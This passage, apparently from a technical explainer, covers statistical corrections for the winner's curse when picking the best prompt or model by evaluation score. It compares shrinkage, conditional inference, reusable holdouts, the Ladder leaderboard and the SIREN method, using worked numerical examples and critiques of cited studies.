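Shared errors also distort step 3. If all candidates share half the noise variance in the example, the variance of their scores is only 4 + 8 = 12. A developer who subtracts the full 16 gets a negative estimate of the true variance and shrinks the lead to zero. Subtracting only the candidate-specific 8 gives a reliability of 1/3, which shrinks the expected lead of 6.1 points to the correct 2.0. The developer can estimate the candidate-specific variance from differences between candidates on the same questions.

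### Conditioning on having won

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) corrects the winner's score without assuming how true values are distributed. If the errors are independent and normal, the winner's score, given that it won, follows a normal curve cut off at the runner-up's score, since a lower score would have lost. The corrected estimate is the true value for which the observed score would be the median of this truncated curve.

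The result depends heavily on the runner-up. Suppose the winner scores 7.9 points above the average candidate and each score has a standard error of 4:

| Runner-up's lead over the average | Corrected estimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8 |
| 5.7 | 4.2 |
| 7.4 | −13.8 |

With 16 candidates, the runner-up's expected lead is about 5.7 points. With the runner-up at that level, the conditional estimate of 4.2 points is much higher than the 1.6 from shrinkage. The conditional estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, whatever the true values are. The shrinkage estimate is right on average over searches in which true values have a standard deviation of 2 points, and it is lower because real leads above 4 points are rare in those searches.

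Conditioning can give absurd estimates and extremely wide intervals when two candidates nearly tie, as in the last row of the table. Andrews and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid that keeps the estimate within a wide interval that is valid for all candidates at once. With Berman and colleagues' settings, the hybrid would change the last estimate from −13.8 to −5.6. In their simulations, the hybrid was more stable than resampling methods, but its intervals were often wider than necessary.

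Zrnic and Fithian's zoom correction produces narrower intervals by concentrating on the candidates that could plausibly have won. In the example, an ordinary 95% interval for a single candidate is ±7.8 points, and one that allows for any of the 16 candidates winning is ±11.8 points. If only two candidates were serious contenders, the interval would need to be about ±8.9. The zoom correction's interval varies between these extremes depending on the data, but it must also allow for uncertainty about which candidates are contenders. Unlike the truncated curve above, the correction works with any pattern of shared error.

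### Reusing a holdout

All these corrections apply to a finished search over a fixed set of candidates. If a developer keeps testing new candidates on the same held-out questions, each result can guide the next attempt, and those questions gradually become another selection set.

Combining sets of answers after seeing their scores can inflate a score faster than best-of-N. Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no questions have random answers, so every method's true accuracy is 50%. The best of 100 sets of random guesses would score about 54%. If a developer instead reversed the answers in each set that scored below 50%, then took a majority vote across all 100 sets on every question, the combined answers would score about 60% on the same questions and 50% on new ones.

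*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that announces a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The developer in the example would then learn almost nothing about most of the 100 sets and couldn't tell which ones to reverse. The guaranteed accuracy improves only with the cube root of the number of questions, apart from a logarithmic term, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as many questions, compared with 100 times for an ordinary average. REUSE, the strict acceptance rule for self-improvement loops, similarly reveals only which candidate the loop accepted.

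*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that compares each candidate's score on the training data with its score on the holdout. If the two are close, the analyst sees only the training score, which reveals almost nothing new about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst sees the holdout score with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. The analyst can therefore test a great many candidates as long as few of them overfit. In a test with random labels, where the correct accuracy was 50%, a classifier seemed about 63% accurate on an ordinary holdout reused many times and close to 50% accurate on the reusable holdout.

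Both methods have to be in place before the search begins. They also need large holdouts, so they suit a public leaderboard with thousands of questions better than a prompt search with 16.

### Matching the correction to the question

Berman and colleagues consider regret and two errors in the winner's score, one relative to the winner's own true value and one relative to the best option's true value. The difference between the two errors is the regret. Suppose two prompts have true accuracies of 70% and 67%, and the worse one wins with a score of 74%. Its score is 7 points above its own true accuracy and 4 points above the better prompt's, so the regret is 3 points.

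The error relative to the winner's own true value matters when deciding whether the winner is worth its cost. Berman and colleagues compared corrections in simulated experiments with two options and 20 to 100 participants. They measured the true difference between the options as Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes.

| True difference | Least bias in the winner's estimate | Best interval | Lowest regret |
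|---|---|---|---|
| None (d = 0) | Cross-fitting | Sample splitting | All equal |
| Small to moderate (d = 0.2 to 0.5) | Cross-fitting | Hybrid or empirical likelihood | No correction |
| Large (d = 0.8) | No correction | Ordinary interval | No correction |

Sample splitting uses one half of the data to choose an option and the other half to evaluate it. Cross-fitting also swaps the halves and averages the two results. Empirical likelihood finds intervals by reweighting the observed data. Berman and colleagues' version first checks whether the options are nearly tied and adjusts the interval width accordingly.

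The values of d in the table don't apply directly to larger tests. A difference of four standard errors corresponds to d = 0.8 with 50 participants per option, but to d = 0.2 with 800. In the larger test, a difference listed as small in the table would therefore be easy to detect and would need little correction.

Splitting the data also makes the choice worse. Suppose two prompts differ by 3 points, and each prompt's score on all the data has an independent standard error of 4 points. Choosing the prompt with the higher score on all the data loses an average of 0.9 points compared with always choosing the better prompt, and using half the data loses 1.1. A developer who can't collect more data can use all of the existing data to choose and correct the estimate afterwards.

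Berman and colleagues also simulated experiments with two to ten options. They calibrated the simulations to the testing platform Optimizely, where they estimate that 82% of options have no effect. Cross-fitting had the least bias when there were few options. Shrinkage had the lowest mean squared error with few options, and bootstrap corrections did better as the number grew. The uncorrected choice always had the lowest regret.

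### SIREN: repeated splits for prompt searches

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, adapted sample splitting to searches over prompts and programs. Their method, SIREN, starts after the search has finished:

1. Freeze a shortlist of candidates from the search.
2. Take questions that the search didn't use and split them at random into two halves.
3. Score every candidate on one half and turn the scores into weights.
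4. Score the candidates on the other half and calculate their weighted average.
5. Repeat this for ten splits and average the results.

Holdout Best-of-N uses the same idea with repeated judge scores instead of questions.

The weights in step 3 are proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ controls how strongly SIREN favours the best candidates. Always taking the top scorer would let one question change the winner when two candidates nearly tie, and the weighting avoids this. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the coverage of 95% intervals based on the top scorer fell to 89.8% near ties, while the coverage of weighted intervals stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

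SIREN calculates the intervals by giving each question a random weight and working out how the estimate would change, including the effect on the candidates' weights. It does this without rerunning the search, so the intervals describe uncertainty for this shortlist and don't include the possibility that another run would have produced a different one.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN with 11 open models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They used random search and DSPy, a toolkit for optimizing prompts, and ran each with four budgets. The table compares SIREN with the naive method, which reports the highest score on the evaluation questions. The last two columns show how often each method correctly judged whether tuning had improved on the default prompt.

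| Subject and search | Naive error (points) | SIREN error (points) | Naive correct, of 44 | SIREN correct, of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random | +3.06 | −0.01 | 21 | 42 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 | 33 | 43 |
| Law, random | +1.90 | +0.08 | 15 | 42 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 | 40 | 40 |

These results make SIREN look better than it is. The reference value for each error comes from applying SIREN's own weighting rule to 100,000 splits of the same table of scores. SIREN uses ten splits of that table, so its result is bound to be close to the reference value.

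The naive method and SIREN also estimate different quantities. Zhang and colleagues set τ to 1 and express scores as fractions, so a prompt that is 10 percentage points more accurate gets only 10.5% more weight. SIREN's estimate is therefore close to the average accuracy of the whole shortlist, while the naive score is for the top prompt. Part of the naive "error" is the top prompt's real advantage over the shortlist average.

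In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues compare each method with a reference for its own selection rule. The average absolute error is then 0.22 points for the naive method and 0.24 for SIREN, and both judge the direction correctly in 165 of 176 cases. The comparison treats each prompt's accuracy on the full table as its true accuracy, so it can't detect luck in which questions the table contains, and naive scores may be more inflated than these errors suggest.

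A simulation with known true values gives clearer evidence of inflation. With 50 equally good candidates and 500 questions, the naive score was 4.3 points too high on average. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 49.3% of the time, compared with 94.4% for SIREN's intervals.

Zhang and colleagues also reran a complete search 20 times with Qwen3-8B on the law questions, testing each result on questions that neither the search nor SIREN had used. SIREN's estimate averaged 32.7%. On the new questions, the weighted mix of prompts scored 32.0% and the prompt chosen by the search scored 32.4%. The estimate was close here, but in a related experiment the interval for the difference between the mix and the chosen prompts ran from −3.0 to +1.9 points, which is too wide to treat them as interchangeable.

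SIREN requires questions that the search hasn't used. A developer who has already chosen one prompt can get an unbiased estimate more simply, by scoring only that prompt on those questions. SIREN is more useful if the developer also wants to use the questions to choose among the shortlisted prompts.

### Correcting for similar prompts

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection*, the preprint that estimated the effective number of prompts in a pool, also compared six ways of reporting the winning prompt's score. It used two small models and three text classification tasks, with up to 100 candidate prompts and between 20 and 200 test questions. The inflation was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions.

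Some corrections subtract a worst-case allowance for luck. A standard allowance for N independent candidates is √(2 log N) standard errors, which is 3.0 for 100 candidates and 1.5 for three. If 100 similar prompts are equivalent to only three independent ones, a correction based on the raw number subtracts twice as much as it should. In the preprint's tests, corrections based on the raw number were worse than no correction. Corrections based on the effective number had a mean squared error at least as low as that of any other method tested, including cross-fitting and a bootstrap.

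However, the preprint's figures are hard to reconcile. The inflation reached 8.8 points with 100 prompts and 100 questions on Subj, a task of telling opinions from facts. A score on 100 questions has a standard error of at most 5 points, so 3.5 independent candidates, the top of the preprint's range, would produce at most about 4.7 points of inflation. The pool would have to behave like at least 15 independent candidates to produce 8.8 points, so a developer should check an effective number of candidates on held-out questions before relying on it.

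The preprint also reports that prompts written by a language model were less varied than handwritten prompts or paraphrases. The effective number of prompts was 2% to 4% of the actual number for the model's prompts and 14% to 24% for the others. Group size could explain some of this difference, because the effective number can't fall below one. Five prompts would have a ratio of at least 20% even if identical.

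With a fixed number of scored answers, the best balance between more prompts and more questions depended on the task. When accuracy was already near its ceiling, it was best to test very few prompts on many questions. Trying more prompts kept helping on tasks with room for improvement, even though the effective number of prompts stayed small.

### Shrinkage compared with fresh scores

A developer can estimate the winner's real lead by shrinking its score or by rescoring the winner on fresh questions. The table compares the two methods for the worked example, assuming an accuracy near 50%, where a standard error of 4 points corresponds to about 156 questions. Rescoring here measures only the winner and takes the average candidate's true value as known.

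| | Shrinkage | Rescoring the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Extra answers | None | 156 |
| Typical error | 1.8 points | 4.0 points |
| Main requirement | The right noise variance and distribution of true values | Questions that played no part in the search |
| Effect of averaging over many searches | Leaves errors caused by wrong assumptions | Reduces the whole error |

Shrinkage has the smaller error here because it uses information from all 16 candidates. Rescoring would need about 780 fresh questions to match it. But the 1.8 points depend on correct assumptions. If the noise variance is wrongly set at 8, the shrinkage estimate is 3.2 points too high on average, while a fresh score remains unbiased. The audits of Hu and Tang's Qwen loops had the same advantage over shrinkage, whose errors on different tasks cancelled out only in the overall average.

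A developer can also combine these methods. If the winner leads by 4 points on 156 fresh questions, the developer can average that lead with the shrunken estimate of 1.6 points, weighting each by the inverse of its error variance. The result is 2.0 points, with a typical error of 1.6 points.

Neither method removes scorer bias. In the earlier example of a scorer with a repeatable error, fresh scores reduced the winner's lead from 8.7 points to 2.9, although the real lead was 1.4. Shrinkage also gives 2.9, because it subtracts only the noise variance of 16 from the total variance of 24 and counts the other 8 as real differences.

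Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found the same problem in management research. Many studies train a model to predict how people would respond to different decisions, choose the decisions with the best predicted results, and report those predictions as the gain. Of the 55 papers they examined, 53 used a predictive model to evaluate the decisions. Some trained a second model on separate data for the evaluation. This removes errors due to chance in the data, but two models of the same kind can make the same systematic mistakes.

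Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a world where no assignment could improve employment over random placement. The standard method still produced estimated gains of around 60%. Published studies of refugee matching had reported gains of 22% to 75%.

Shrinkage can account for scorer bias if an independent scorer also rates the candidates. Errors that the two scorers don't share cancel on average in the covariance of their scores, which leaves the variance of the true values. In the example, the covariance is 4, and multiplying the lead of 8.7 points by 4/24 gives the correct 1.4 points. The independent scorer has to rate many candidates because a covariance from only 16 is very noisy.
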